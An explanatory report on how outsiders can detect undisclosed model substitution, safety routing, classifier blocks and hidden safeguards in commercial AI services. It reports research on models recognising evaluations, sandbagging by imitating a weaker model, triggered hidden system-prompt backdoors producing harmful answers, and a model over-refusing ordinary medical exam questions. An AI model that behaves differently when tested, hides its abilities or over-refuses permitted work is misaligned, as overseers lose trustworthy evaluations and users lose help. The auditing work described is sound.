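The Kimi case shows that turning off a model's reasoning can make it look as if the provider swapped in another model. Other providers' versions of K2.5 reason before they answer, but this endpoint didn't. When Parikh turned reasoning off at the other providers, the three that returned usable answers also resembled Kimi K2. Still, the answers alone can't rule out that this endpoint was serving K2.

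On October 14, Parikh reported the Llama finding to the provider and to OpenRouter. The provider replied that it served Meta's official release of the model and did not address the token counts. OpenRouter found the requests in its records and reproduced the counts the next day. By October 20, it no longer listed the endpoint. Neither company publicly explained why requests for Llama went to Gemma, so the finding supports a claim of substitution but not of deliberate deception.

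The method always picks one of the models it has profiles for. Parikh did not test whether it can recognise when a model is unknown, and says it will assign an unknown model to its nearest relative. This limit matters for safety routing because a specialised safety model with no public profile would probably look like the ordinary model the company made it from.

### What token counts reveal

The token counts were useful in the Llama case because model families divide text into tokens differently. The program that does this is called a tokenizer. Xi uses it as one stage of a four-stage procedure for identifying anonymous models:

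1. Use archived web pages to establish what the marketplace said about the model at launch, such as how much text it could accept.
2. Search the marketplace's catalogue for models with the same specifications.
3. Compare token counts with those of the remaining candidates.
4. Check the result against the model's behaviour, such as its error messages or whether it can read images.

For the third stage, suppose a service adds a fixed hidden prompt to every message. If the text splits cleanly where the hidden prompt ends, then

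reported count = tokens in the hidden prompt + tokens in the user's message

When two services use the same tokenizer, subtracting one count from the other cancels out the second term. Only the difference between the hidden prompts remains, and it stays constant however long the message is. For Ox Alpha and GLM-5.3-Flash, the counts were 102 and 27 for one short question and 197 and 122 for a long English passage, a difference of 75 both times.

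The researcher needs long messages because unrelated models can match by accident on short ones. Xi found three unrelated models whose difference from Ox Alpha was constant or almost constant on short questions. With a larger set of messages, the differences for one of them ranged from 69 to 77.

By August 23, three days after Ox Alpha appeared, Xi's measurements pointed to the GLM-5.3 line, and Zhipu confirmed this on August 26. This was the procedure's only complete test on an anonymous model whose identity later became public. Xi relies on dated files as evidence of the timing and did not publish a prediction before the announcement.

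#### A simulated switch

In an experiment closer to undisclosed routing, Xi simulated a service that kept the same label but silently changed the model behind it. While the service used GLM-5.3, its token counts matched a GLM-5.3 reference on all five test messages. After it switched to GPT-4o mini, the differences from that reference ranged from −7 to 23 tokens, so the auditor could detect the change without reading the answers.

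A determined provider could hide which model it serves by reporting false counts. In another experiment, Xi served a Kimi model under the name GLM-5.3 and forged the counts to match, and the comparison failed to detect the substitution. The model's self-report still identified it as Kimi, but a provider that forged the counts could also write a system prompt to prevent that.

Accurate token counts don't always identify the model either. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a tokenizer, as do the two Mistral releases in Parikh's unresolved case, so a switch within either pair might leave the counts unchanged. This is a serious problem for safety routing, where the fallback normally comes from the same company. But in Anthropic's example of a fallback from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, the two input counts for the same request differ by four tokens. The difference could come from the tokenizer or a hidden prompt,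 but a researcher could notice the change in either case.

Token counts can reveal hidden prompts even when nobody has switched the model. For the question "What is today's date?", OpenRouter billed 12 input tokens with GPT-4o and 1,247 with Grok 4.7. Most of the surplus was identical from call to call, which points to a long fixed prompt that the user never sees. But Parikh also found five models that gave the correct date although the bill showed no extra tokens, so a normal count doesn't prove that the provider added nothing.

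### Why these tests transfer poorly to safety routing

In the studies above, the substitute answers every request or a random share of them. A safety router chooses which requests to divert by what they contain, and Zhu and colleagues' version of the mixture formula allows for this by letting the share depend on the prompt x:

served(x) = (1 − q(x)) · reference(x) + q(x) · substitute(x)

A sensible safety router presumably has q(x) = 0 for "Name a bird". The served answers then come from the same distribution as the reference answers, so no number of them will reveal the router. A researcher could put all 96 of Parikh's questions to ChatGPT and correctly identify the model the user selected, but learn nothing about which model answers a message about self-harm.

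Sending a random sample of ordinary messages would hardly help. OpenAI estimates that about 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts. If a router diverted only those, the test of averages in the table would need 400 million answers. Even the test for impossible answers would need about 12,000, of which roughly six would come from the substitute. The researcher therefore has to send messages that are likely to trigger the router, which creates other difficulties.

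#### Follow-up questions can reach a different model

In September 2025, OpenAI's router chose a model separately for each message. Suppose a user who had selected GPT-4o sent a distressed message and the safety model answered it. If she then asked, "Which model wrote that?", the router might send her question to GPT-4o because it contains no sign of distress. GPT-4o could truthfully give its own name, and she would wrongly conclude that no switch had happened. Asking forty one-word questions would fail in the same way, because it would identify only the model that answered those questions.

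The router might also take the earlier conversation into account and keep her on the safety model for a while. She can't tell from outside which of these happened, so a follow-up that points to GPT-4o is weak evidence of which model answered the previous message.

A researcher studying a diverted answer has only that one piece of text. She could add a fingerprinting question to the sensitive message, but one answer identifies very little, since even five give the right model only 28% of the time. To collect enough answers, she would have to trigger the router dozens of times and hope that it chose the same model each time. Parikh's profiles also come from questions sent on their own, so the sensitive text around a question could change the answer even if the model stayed the same.

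Repeated trials may not be independent either, although Zhang and colleagues' calculations assume they are. If a provider flags an account or keeps a conversation on the fallback model, as Anthropic's sticky routing does, twenty diverted answers may all result from one routing decision.

#### Consumer apps add hidden text

A chat app may add a system prompt, saved memories and safety summaries to a message, and each of these can change the answers. Parikh measured the effect of two very short system prompts on 14 models. The prompt "You are a helpful assistant." lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 percentage points, and one that called the model Ava lowered it by 9 to 16. Real apps use much longer prompts and may change them without notice.

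System prompts cause more errors in tests that look for any difference. When Wang and colleagues added system prompts to genuine models in *AgentProv*, the MMD test wrongly reported a different model 67% of the time and the rank-based test 53%. Their alternative ignores the text and records which tool a model picks from several that do the same job, such as Gmail or Outlook for sending an email. It gave a false alarm in only 7% of cases and still told all 630 pairs of different models apart. However, the researcher must define the tools, which is possible through an API but normally not in a consumer chat app.

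#### There is no trusted reference

An auditor checking a Llama reseller can download Llama to use as a reference. For a closed model, Wang and colleagues use the maker's official API instead, which works well for checking resellers. In a study of safety routing, however, the maker is the company under suspicion. Its API may use the same router as the app, have its own safeguards, or serve a slightly different version of the model. A difference between the API and the app could therefore come from the safeguards or the model version rather than routing, and a match could mean that both route the message in the same way.

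The substitute model may also be unavailable for testing. Outsiders had no documented way to select `gpt-5-chat-safety` and profile it. Anthropic's fallbacks are easier to study because developers can request Opus 4.8 by name. Cai and colleagues regard hardware-backed proof of which model is running as more robust than tests of the model's text, but such proof requires the provider's cooperation.

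The tests are more promising when routing persists. When OpenAI's checks moved a whole Codex account to GPT-5.2, harmless questions from that account would also have reached the fallback model. A researcher could put the same questions to an affected and an unaffected account on the same day, with the same client and settings, and compare the answers. If the two accounts' answers used to match and one account's answers changed after a warning, that would be good evidence that the provider had begun to treat the accounts differently. The researcher would still need to rule out a new hidden prompt or a changed reasoning setting before concluding that a different model was answering.

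## How can a classifier's block be told apart from the model's own refusal?

A chatbot can display the same refusal, such as "Sorry, I can't help with that", for any of four reasons. The model may have learned in training to decline such requests, or it may be following an instruction in the system prompt. An input classifier may have blocked the prompt before it reached the model, or an output classifier may have blocked the model's answer.

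The source of a refusal matters to anyone studying safety routing, because a classifier that blocks a message can also cause a switch to another model, whereas a refusal written by the requested model involves no switch. It also matters to the person who was refused, because a provider can usually adjust an over-sensitive classifier without retraining the model.

### Signs of a block in the traffic

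Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, recorded what blocks look like in five chat products. In March 2025 they asked each service 80 politically sensitive questions in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, repeating every question five times. They used the ordinary web pages, decrypted the traffic, and compared the text that reached the browser with the text on the screen. The filters in these products enforce political censorship rather than the safety policies described so far, but they act at the same points in a message's path.

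| Service | Block before the answer | Block during or after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | A content-filter stop reason and no answer | The same stop reason after part of an answer |
| Kimi | A content-filter event and no answer | The same event after part of an answer |
| Qwen | An error that gives the stage as `input` | An error that gives the stage as `output` |
| Doubao | A stock apology and a pop-up | An answer that breaks off into the same apology, and a pop-up |
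| Baidu-Chat | A pop-up, with no search and no answer | A complete answer, of which the page displays only part |

The most direct sign of a classifier's block is a stop reason that names a filter. DeepSeek ends an ordinary answer with the reason `stop` and a blocked one with `content_filter`. Anthropic's API has the refusal fields described earlier. General error codes are much weaker evidence. Qwen rejects a blocked prompt with HTTP status 400, which servers also return for badly formed requests. DeepSeek, Kimi and Anthropic's API report their blocks under the success code. Rate limits also cause errors, so Ablove and colleagues' software set aside any question that hit a rate limit and sent it again.

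Fixed wording can also indicate a block, especially if it arrives all at once. Doubao's apology, Chinese for "Sorry, I can't answer your question," came in a single event instead of streaming in pieces. But a reply can arrive whole for other reasons, such as a server returning a stored copy of an earlier reply or a relay holding the pieces and delivering them together. Models learn stock apologies in training, so identical wording alone doesn't prove that a filter wrote the reply. Ablove and colleagues therefore counted an input block in Doubao only if the apology was the whole answer and the service also sent a pop-up suggesting a change of subject.

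An answer with no generated tokens suggests that something stopped the request before the model began to write. A lost connection can also produce an empty answer, as can a reasoning model that reaches its token limit before it writes any visible text. A broken connection normally ends the stream without a closing event or a final token count, which helps to distinguish it from the other cases. Other events in the stream can show more precisely when the block happened. DeepSeek, Kimi and Baidu-Chat sometimes sent the browser a list of search results and then blocked the answer, so in those cases the service had initially let the prompt through.

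A block that comes before generation may also arrive unusually fast, since the model never runs. The researcher should measure the time to the first token, not the total time, because the model's own refusals are short and finish quickly too. A quiet server also shortens the wait, as does prompt caching, in which the server reuses its earlier work on text it has already processed, so she needs to compare the refusal with ordinary prompts of similar length sent in the same hour. A fast refusal then adds some support to other signs but can't identify a classifier by itself.

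### Text that streams and is then withdrawn

The most striking sign is an answer that starts to appear and then vanishes. When Ablove and colleagues asked Qwen "Who is the leader of China?", the server sent a full answer naming Xi Jinping, but the page ended up showing only an error. The error began "There was an issue connecting to Qwen2.5-Max" and mentioned inappropriate content only after that, so a user reading quickly could have blamed the network.

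The withdrawn text was often nearly complete. On DeepSeek and Qwen, the blocked answers that reached the browser were on average almost as long as ordinary ones, while Kimi's were shorter. Baidu-Chat sent the whole answer and then hid most of it, sometimes leaving only a word or two on the page.

Withdrawn text is good evidence that the model did not refuse, because it was in the middle of answering. A model can switch to an apology partway through, but that wouldn't cause the client to delete the earlier text. Doubao is harder to judge because it leaves the partial answer on the page and adds an apology as if the model had written it, so only the pop-up reveals the filter.

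A slow browser or a fault in the page can also cut an answer short. Ablove and colleagues ruled out browser lag in Baidu-Chat because the answers to particular questions disappeared repeatedly across runs. That reasoning is sound for those questions, but a single truncated page could still be the result of a fault.

Repeating a question also helps to show which kind of classifier acted. DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao blocked the same questions at the input stage in all five runs. At the output stage, only 29 of 349 affected questions were blocked every time. An input classifier reads the same prompt in each run, while an output classifier reads a new answer that may not contain the sensitive phrase. But a model's trained refusals can also be consistent or erratic, so repetition separates input blocks from output blocks better than it separates either from trained refusals.

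### Measuring a guardrail's share of the refusals

Researchers who run both the guardrail and the model can count the two sources of refusals exactly. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, did this with guardrails that check each prompt before the model runs and answer the blocked ones with a fixed refusal. If the guardrail blocks a prompt, the model never receives it, so no refusal can belong to both. The guardrail's share is then

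share = guardrail blocks / (guardrail blocks + model refusals)

The researchers counted a response as a block only when it matched the guardrail's fixed refusal exactly. A search for similar wording would have counted some of the model's own apologies as blocks. Another language model judged which of the responses that got past the guardrail were refusals.

The main experiment placed WildGuard, a text-only guardrail, in front of two openly available models, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. The prompts were harmful requests from a public safety benchmark, rewritten in some settings to disguise their purpose. Zhang and colleagues varied what the guardrail could read and found very different shares. The counts below are per 100 prompts.

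| What the guardrail read | Guardrail blocks | Model refusals | Guardrail's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, because the request was in an image | 0 | All the refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The case in the last row can't occur in a real product, because a deployed guardrail receives only what the user sends. It can easily occur in an evaluation, where the test software has both versions of the request and may give the guardrail the wrong one. If a published table reported only total refusals, readers couldn't tell the three settings apart.

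Two systems can also refuse almost equally often for different reasons. When the requests were in images, InternVL3 refused or had its answers blocked 100 times out of 100 behind a guardrail that reads images, and it refused 91 times behind a text-only one. The image-reading guardrail produced 99 of the 100 refusals, and the text-only one produced none of the 91.

#### What the model would have refused anyway

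The share shows which component issued a refusal, but not what would have happened without the guardrail. To find that out, Zhang and colleagues also ran the models with no guardrail. When the harmful requests arrived as plain text, WildGuard blocked all 100 for each model, so its share was 100% for both. Without the guardrail, InternVL3 refused 96 of those requests and Pixtral refused 14. Adding it therefore made a large difference only for the weaker model, reducing the number of harmful answers from 45 to 0 for Pixtral and from 5 to 0 for InternVL3.

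The researchers thought of the analysis after collecting the first data, so they registered two predictions and tested them on 20 new sets of responses. Both predictions were correct, and a repeat of the experiment gave nearly the same counts. Refusals are not always clear-cut, however. Of 5,000 responses, 5.2% counted as both a refusal and a harmful answer, typically because the model declined and then partly complied.

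#### What outsiders can't establish

Zhang and colleagues could count blocks exactly because they knew the guardrail's fixed refusal. An outsider testing a commercial product doesn't know this refusal and can't switch the guardrail off. Research that Zhang and colleagues cite shows that outsiders can still recognise some guardrail products from their behaviour.

Black-box tests also can't distinguish a guardrail that never received some content from one that received it and let it pass. Zhang and colleagues could make this distinction for the text-only guardrails because they ran them and knew that no image reached them. They make no such claim about someone else's guardrail.

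When the researchers sent Claude Sonnet 4.6 one type of disguised request, Anthropic's API returned empty responses for 82% to 93% of prompts. They counted these as refusals, attributed them to a content filter in the API, and left them out of one of their main comparisons. A filter is a likely explanation, but the researchers inferred it from the empty responses and could not inspect it.

### Refusals in the model's own words

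Once a researcher has ruled out a classifier, she still has to determine whether the refusal came from the model's training or its instructions. This is often impossible from the client, because in both cases the model writes the refusal itself, at normal speed and with a normal token count.

Added instructions can make a model refuse much more often. Zhang and colleagues also tested SAGE, a defence that surrounds the user's message with instructions to check it for harm. On 100 harmless prompts, SAGE raised the refusal rate from 4% to 59% for GPT-4o mini, from 11% to 91% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 3% to 14% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. SAGE has no fixed refusal message, so an exact-match search would have attributed all of these refusals to the models. API users can leave the system prompt empty, but users of a consumer app can't remove the provider's instructions and usually can't read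 them.

Researchers can test the effect of training more directly when a model is openly available, because they can run it without the provider's servers. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the political refusals of DeepSeek's R1 model also appear in models distilled from it (trained to imitate its answers). A filter on DeepSeek's API can't explain refusals in those models, so at least part of the behaviour comes from training.

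*R1dacted* (2025) calls a refusal "global" when R1 and reference models such as OpenAI's o1, Gemini and Llama all decline a topic, and "local" when only R1 does. A local refusal suggests a policy particular to one company. It doesn't show whether the refusal came from the model itself or from a filter on the company's servers, because either would produce the same contrast.

### Claude Fable 5 on medical questions

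Counting refusals as failures sharply cut Fable 5's GPQA Diamond score, and it can also distort the model's ranking against others. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) compares Fable 5 with Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 on eight sets of medical questions. The researchers used the companies' APIs with no system prompt, asked each question once and scored the answers against fixed keys. They recorded a refusal if the API's stop reason indicated one or if the text matched a list of typical refusal phrases.

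Fable 5 refused questions in six of the eight sets. The other models refused 0.4% or less of the questions in each text set. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the two figures marked "about" follow from the paper's other numbers.

| Question set | Fable 5 refused | Fable 5, all questions | Fable 5, answered questions | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 222 of 1,273 (17.4%) | 79.7 | 96.6 | 96.0 (GPT-5) |
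| PubMedQA | 200 of 1,000 (20.0%) | 65.0 | 81.3 | 76.6 (Opus 4.6) |
| MedXpertQA, text | 305 of 2,450 (12.4%) | 57.7 | 66.1 | 54.6 (GPT-5) |
| MedXpertQA, images | 32 of 400 (8.0%) | about 74 | 80.2 | 67.2 (GPT-5) |
| PathVQA | 71 of 171 (41.5%) | about 17 | 29.3 | 21.6 (Opus 4.8) |
| RareBench | 1,115 of 1,122 (99.4%) | 0.4 | Only 6 answers | 27.7 (GPT-5) |

When Okonkwo and colleagues leave out refused questions, Fable 5 ranks first of the four models on MedQA, which imitates US medical licensing exams, and on PubMedQA, which asks about research abstracts. When refusals count as wrong answers, it ranks last on both, which could make Anthropic's newer model appear to know less medicine than its predecessors. On the two MedXpertQA sets, which test specialist knowledge, it ranks first either way.

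The second ranking is also flawed because it compares Fable 5's score on the questions it answered with the other models' scores on all the questions. On MedQA, Fable 5 refused 222 questions and answered 36 incorrectly. All three other models answered 215 of those 258 correctly, so GPT-5 must have been right on at least 179 of the refused questions. Depending on how it did on the other 43 refused questions, GPT-5 scored between 95.1% and 99.2% on the questions that Fable 5 answered. Fable 5 scored 96.6% on them, so either model could be ahead.

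A fair test of knowledge would score every model on the same questions and report refusal rates next to the scores. Someone choosing a model for a clinic would also need its accuracy on all questions, including those it refused, since a refusal leaves the doctor without an answer.

#### Did a classifier cause the refusals?

Most of the evidence suggests a classifier. Every RareBench refusal came with the stop reason `refusal` and no text. On the MedXpertQA text questions, 266 of the 305 refusals were empty, which is consistent with a classifier blocking the input. The other 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning, which is consistent with an output classifier interrupting the answer. Blank replies alone would have been weaker evidence, because a response can be unusable without being a refusal. GPT-5 refused none of the 1,122 RareBench cases, but the researchers could score only 1,079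 of its responses.

The refused questions were also concentrated in basic science. On MedQA, 92.3% of the refused questions came from Step 1, the basic-science part of the exam, compared with 45.1% of the questions Fable 5 answered. On the MedXpertQA image questions, basic science made up 62.5% of the refusals and 13.6% of the comparison group. A classifier that reacts to biology would produce this pattern, but a model trained to be cautious about biology might too.

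Okonkwo and colleagues do not say what caused the refusals. They note that the refused questions were ordinary exam material, unlike the pathogen-design example in Anthropic's release documents. But Anthropic says its biology safeguards are deliberately conservative, so false alarms on exam questions are plausible.

The researchers also found that the API gave the model's name as Fable 5, never Opus 4.8, in all 1,945 refusals, and saw this as a departure from the fallback Anthropic describes. But the fallback is optional in the API, and the paper's description of its method doesn't mention turning it on, so Fable 5 is the name one would expect from the documentation. The researchers list the stop reason among the data they logged, but not the API's policy category, which might have settled the question.

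Results on RareBench, a test of diagnosing rare diseases from lists of symptoms, show how hard it is to infer a classifier's rule. The researchers repeated the 1,115 refused cases with more neutral wording, and Fable 5 refused 1,011 of them again. The reported refusal rate varied by the source of the cases, from 99.7% in a collection dominated by inherited metabolic disorders to 48.8% in a smaller one where the answered cases were mostly autoimmune diseases. The paper attributes these rates to the original wording, but they correspond to a total of 1,011 refusals, so they evidently come from the repeat.

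The researchers also describe three cases of Marfan syndrome, a connective tissue disorder, from the same source. The prompts contained only symptoms, and Fable 5 answered two and refused the third. The researchers take this as a sign that the diagnosis doesn't fully determine the outcome, but an input classifier would not have received the diagnosis and could have treated the cases differently because the listed symptoms differed.

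## Which interventions leave no trace on the client?

The methods described so far depend on a signal the researcher can observe, such as a field, an error, a delay or a measurable change in the answers. A provider that makes a few answers slightly worse without changing the model's name may leave none of these. The clearest public case is a safeguard that Anthropic built into Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and replaced within two days.

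### Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 with a 319-page system card. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, there was an immediate outcry over Anthropic's plan, stated on page 13, to make the model less useful for requests aimed at developing frontier language models. Anthropic's examples were building pretraining pipelines (software for the first and largest stage of training), setting up training across many machines, and designing AI chips.

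Anthropic originally wrote that certain Fable 5 safeguards "will not be visible to the user", in a passage that Willison (2026) copied in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* before the company changed it. Anthropic said Fable 5 would use "methods such as" prompt modification, steering vectors or PEFT instead of falling back to a different model. It estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

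Anthropic has since replaced these sentences, as it notes in the card's changelog for June 11. Elsewhere in the card, it describes the first version as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". *Fable 5's Secret Sabotage*, an essay critical of the company, says Anthropic has never confirmed which of the methods it used.

A recording of the traffic would probably have looked normal. The request and the reply would both have named Fable 5, correctly, because Fable 5 wrote the reply. Added instructions might have raised the input token count, but a steering vector adds no tokens. Anthropic reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in Mythos 5, but that with the launched version the model showed no more apparent distress than the unmodified model did. If the reasoning failures were also gone, outsiders would have had little to notice.

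Anthropic's two estimates suggest that the safeguard affected organisations very unevenly. Across all traffic, it would have affected about 3 requests in 10,000. But if the affected organisations sent an average amount of traffic, it would have affected roughly 30% of their requests or more. They may well be heavy users, which would lower that share. Even so, a company training its own models could have encountered the safeguard regularly while almost everyone else never did.

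The safeguard became known because Anthropic described it in its card. A Hacker News reader quoted the passage 52 minutes after someone posted the card there on release day. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* instead reports that researchers found Fable 5 quietly rerouting requests to a lesser model. That contradicts the card, which ruled out a change of model. This matters for detection because Anthropic's fallbacks put a second model's name in the response, and this safeguard would not have.

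Anthropic hid only the safeguard on frontier AI development. Its measure against distillation is also aimed at people building rival models, so the two are easy to confuse, but the original passage lists distillation among the visible interventions, with cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The revised card still treats distillation as a separate trigger.

### The argument over hiding it

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert set out his objections on release day in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He accepted Anthropic's open restrictions on cybersecurity and biology, even if the filters were frustrating. But he called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned". He asked why Anthropic had not used a classifier to downgrade AI research requests, as it did in the other areas, and suspected that the company wanted to protect its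 lead.

Evaluators had a more practical complaint, that a hidden safeguard lowers the score on some tasks without marking them. When a fallback is labelled, they can separate the tasks that each model completed, as Agents' Last Exam did. Understanding AI reports that critics expected hidden safeguards to prevent academic researchers from benchmarking the model. *Fable 5's Secret Sabotage* quotes Louis-François Bouchard making the same point about everyday engineering, where a weak answer could now reflect either the model's limit or an intervention.

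According to the revised card, Anthropic restricted these requests because it worries about helping other developers build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards, though it is uncertain how severe that risk is. In its apology, which Willison (2026) reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic said it hid the restriction because users can probe a visible safeguard, so a visible one has to be robust, and that takes time. It said it could aim an invisible one more narrowly and release the model quickly "with very few false positives".

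The reasoning is plausible. Notices help people find wordings that get through, so the provider has to broaden its detection to catch those too, which also flags more harmless requests.

But hiding a safeguard also removes the best check on whether its false positives are rare. The day after the release, Understanding AI's writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and saw a notice that the app had downgraded the request. By the time the article appeared, the question got a normal answer. If a hidden safeguard had made the same mistake, the writer would have seen only a poor explanation of protein and had no false positive to report.

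Late on June 10, Anthropic announced that flagged requests would fall back visibly to Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason for each refusal. "We made the wrong tradeoff," it told WIRED, and apologised. The statement included no estimate of how many more harmless requests the visible version would flag.

The change answered Lambert's question about the classifier. He credited Anthropic for acting quickly but wrote that the change did not fully repair the broken trust. Willison would have preferred the company to drop this category of refusals altogether. By contrast, the LessWrong review *claude fable 5 and mythos 5 the system card* considers it legitimate for Anthropic to keep rivals from using its models to develop their own, though it calls the hidden version of the restriction a serious mistake.

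### What never reaches the client

Even a complete recording of the traffic shows only what the server sent, which may leave out much of what it did. A client needs only the text and a few technical fields to display an answer, so the provider can leave out the classifier's score, the reason for the routing decision and any note that the server applied a steering vector. If it does, no proxy, debug log or search of the client's code can recover them.

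The provider chooses what goes in the fields that reach the client, so a model name can be false, or true but incomplete. Under Fable 5's original design, "Fable 5" would have been a fair name for a model with the usual weights and a steering vector, but the user would still have received a worse answer than the name led her to expect.

The client also can't see rules tied to an account's history, and a new test account has no history to trigger them. A researcher can compare it with a volunteer's older account, but the two will differ in many ways, and she won't know which difference the provider uses.

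A provider could recognise the tester, because hundreds of similar questions from one account are unusual and a relay can change a client's headers, as it does with Claude Code. If the server treated such traffic more favourably, the tester would accurately record behaviour that ordinary users never get.

### Cars that recognised the test

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected when a car was on a dynamometer, the rollers that laboratories use to test emissions. During a test, the software changed the engine's settings so that the car polluted much less than it did on the road. Regulators call such a component a defeat device.

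Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, applies the term to AI and requires three elements:

- **A discriminator.** Some property of the input, π, occurs at different rates in tests and in ordinary use, so P(π in tests) ≠ P(π in use).
- **A concealed swap.** The system behaves systematically differently when π is present, and neither the system nor its operator has declared π as a trigger.
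- **A gap.** The average score on the test's stated criterion is higher in tests than in ordinary use, by some amount Δ > 0.

A filter that openly refuses a request is not a defeat device, because it doesn't conceal the swap. Fable 5's hidden safeguard doesn't seem to qualify either, since Anthropic had declared the trigger in the card. Without that disclosure, it would have come closer to qualifying, because most benchmarks contain few requests about training frontier models and their scores would have slightly overstated what affected companies received. Ferrara's definition doesn't require intent, so a provider could meet it without trying to fool anyone.

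Ferrara's clearest example of a trigger outside the prompt's content is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. In April 2025 Meta submitted one version to LMArena, a leaderboard where people compare pairs of answers, and released a different one to the public. The submitted version briefly ranked second. Ferrara treats this routing of leaderboard queries to a special version as the discriminator. The comparison with Volkswagen's emissions software is imperfect, because the submitted model had "Experimental" in its name and no software had to detect a test. The case still shows that a score can belong to a system the public never uses.

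A model can also learn to recognise tests without anyone building a detector. Ferrara cites an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished evaluations from ordinary use with an AUC of 0.83, meaning it would rate a random evaluation as more test-like than a random ordinary conversation 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. None of the six cases Ferrara uses to explain the definition involves a provider hiding safety routing from outside testers, so for routing this remains a possibility to check.

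An independent team at West Virginia University found the discrepancy that led to the EPA's case against Volkswagen by measuring cars on the road, where the software did not detect a test. Ferrara proposes an equivalent check for AI, varying one possible trigger at a time and looking for a change in behaviour concentrated around that trigger. For routing, a researcher could send the same prompt from a browser and through a relay, from a new account and an old one, or once in a normal conversation and once in a batch of 300. This method only tests the triggers she thinks of.

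### Altered systems that pass ordinary tests

*Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether deliberate changes to an AI system can be detected from its answers. The study divided a system into six components: the model, the system prompt, the tools, the documents it can retrieve, the supporting software, and a postprocessor that edits the finished text. Each of six altered versions changed one component. These versions and an unaltered one were given 120 synthetic tasks, using three pairs of models and three random seeds, for a total of 7,560 scored examples.

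Simple rules accepted 88.6% of the altered answers, and GPT-5 nano, acting as a judge, accepted 94.1%. Su and colleagues conclude that stronger judges are worse at detecting alterations. Part of the increase may be leniency, since GPT-5 nano also accepted more of the unaltered system's answers (99.7%, compared with 97.6% for the rules). A second result is stronger evidence against expecting a capable judge to notice alterations. When the researchers told GPT-5 nano to look for signs of a changed system, it flagged 54.0% of answers from the unaltered system and 52.6% of those from the one with an altered prompt.

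Tests detected a change when they happened to cover the behaviour it affected. For example, the altered postprocessor passed most tasks but failed every task that checked whether the system would reveal a secret.

In the experiment closest to safety routing, Su and colleagues hid an instruction in the system prompt that took effect only when the user's message contained a particular trigger. On ordinary tasks without the trigger, the altered systems made the same decisions as the unaltered ones at least 96.6% of the time. The researchers then sent 58 new prompts containing the trigger. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 48% of them, Qwen2.5 7B to 81% and Qwen2.5 14B to all 58. On ordinary tasks, Qwen2.5 7B's harm rate was 13.3% with or without the instruction.

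The researchers tested small open models on synthetic tasks and planted the trigger themselves, so the study can't show how often commercial systems contain anything similar. They also compared the models' decisions, not their exact wording. A hidden instruction can change a model's phrasing even when it isn't triggered, and it lengthens the prompt, so a fingerprinting test or token counts might have revealed it where task scores did not.

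Su and colleagues propose comparing cryptographic hashes of the components with a declared list. This check caught all six alterations without examining any answers, but it covers only the listed components. When the researchers moved the hidden instruction into the chat template, an unlisted file that formats messages for the model, the hashes still matched even though 86.2% of the triggered answers were harmful. An outsider can't run this check on a commercial service because the files are on the provider's servers.

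#### A limit on every test of answers

The paper also proves a limit that applies to any test based only on a system's answers. Let ε be the average total variation distance between the two systems' answers, taken over the prompts the researcher draws from. A test's advantage is the probability that it raises an alarm for the altered system minus the probability that it raises one for the unaltered system. With N independent prompts,

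advantage ≤ N · ε

If ε is zero, the advantage is zero however many prompts she sends.

Suppose a safeguard affects 0.03% of messages, Anthropic's figure, and changes each affected answer so completely that the unmodified model could never have written it. Then ε is 0.0003, and the advantage from 1,000 messages drawn at random from ordinary traffic is at most 0.3. A test that raises false alarms 5% of the time would detect the safeguard at most 35% of the time. Subtler changes would lower that limit.

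### When exact imitation is undetectable

Bouchard's question, whether a weak answer reflects the model's limit or an intervention, has a formal counterpart. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, studies models that hide an ability during an evaluation. He describes an agent in two steps, a perception map P that determines which inputs it can tell apart and an emission map E that turns what it perceives into a reply. Its behaviour is the combination

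β(s) = E(P(s))

for each input s. Suppose model B can distinguish every pair of inputs that a weaker model C can. B can then ignore the finer distinctions and give C's reply to every input. Once the two behaviours are the same function, any evaluator who sees only the replies receives identical evidence from both, however she chooses her questions and however skilled she is.

The result depends on several assumptions:

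- The imitation is exact, for every input the evaluator might send.
- The agent carries no memory from one question to the next. Mahran handles randomness by counting the random seed as part of the input.
- The evaluator sees only behaviour, and has no access to the model's internals or the provider's records.

Mahran also proves only that a suitable emission map exists, not that a real model could find or compute it. The result doesn't cover inexact imitation or systems with memory. Account flags and sticky routing give commercial products memory by making a reply depend on earlier messages, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to them. This gap offers little reassurance, because memory gives a provider more ways to vary its behaviour.

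Mahran doesn't discuss providers, but among their possible interventions, the result best fits a hidden reduction in ability. If Anthropic had made Fable 5 answer certain questions exactly as a less capable model would, no series of questions could have shown whether the weakness was natural. Someone with access to the unmodified model could have compared the two, but the public had only the modified one. Mahran also warns that a detector that treats poor answers as a sign of concealment will flag models that really are weak and miss those that imitate weakness well.

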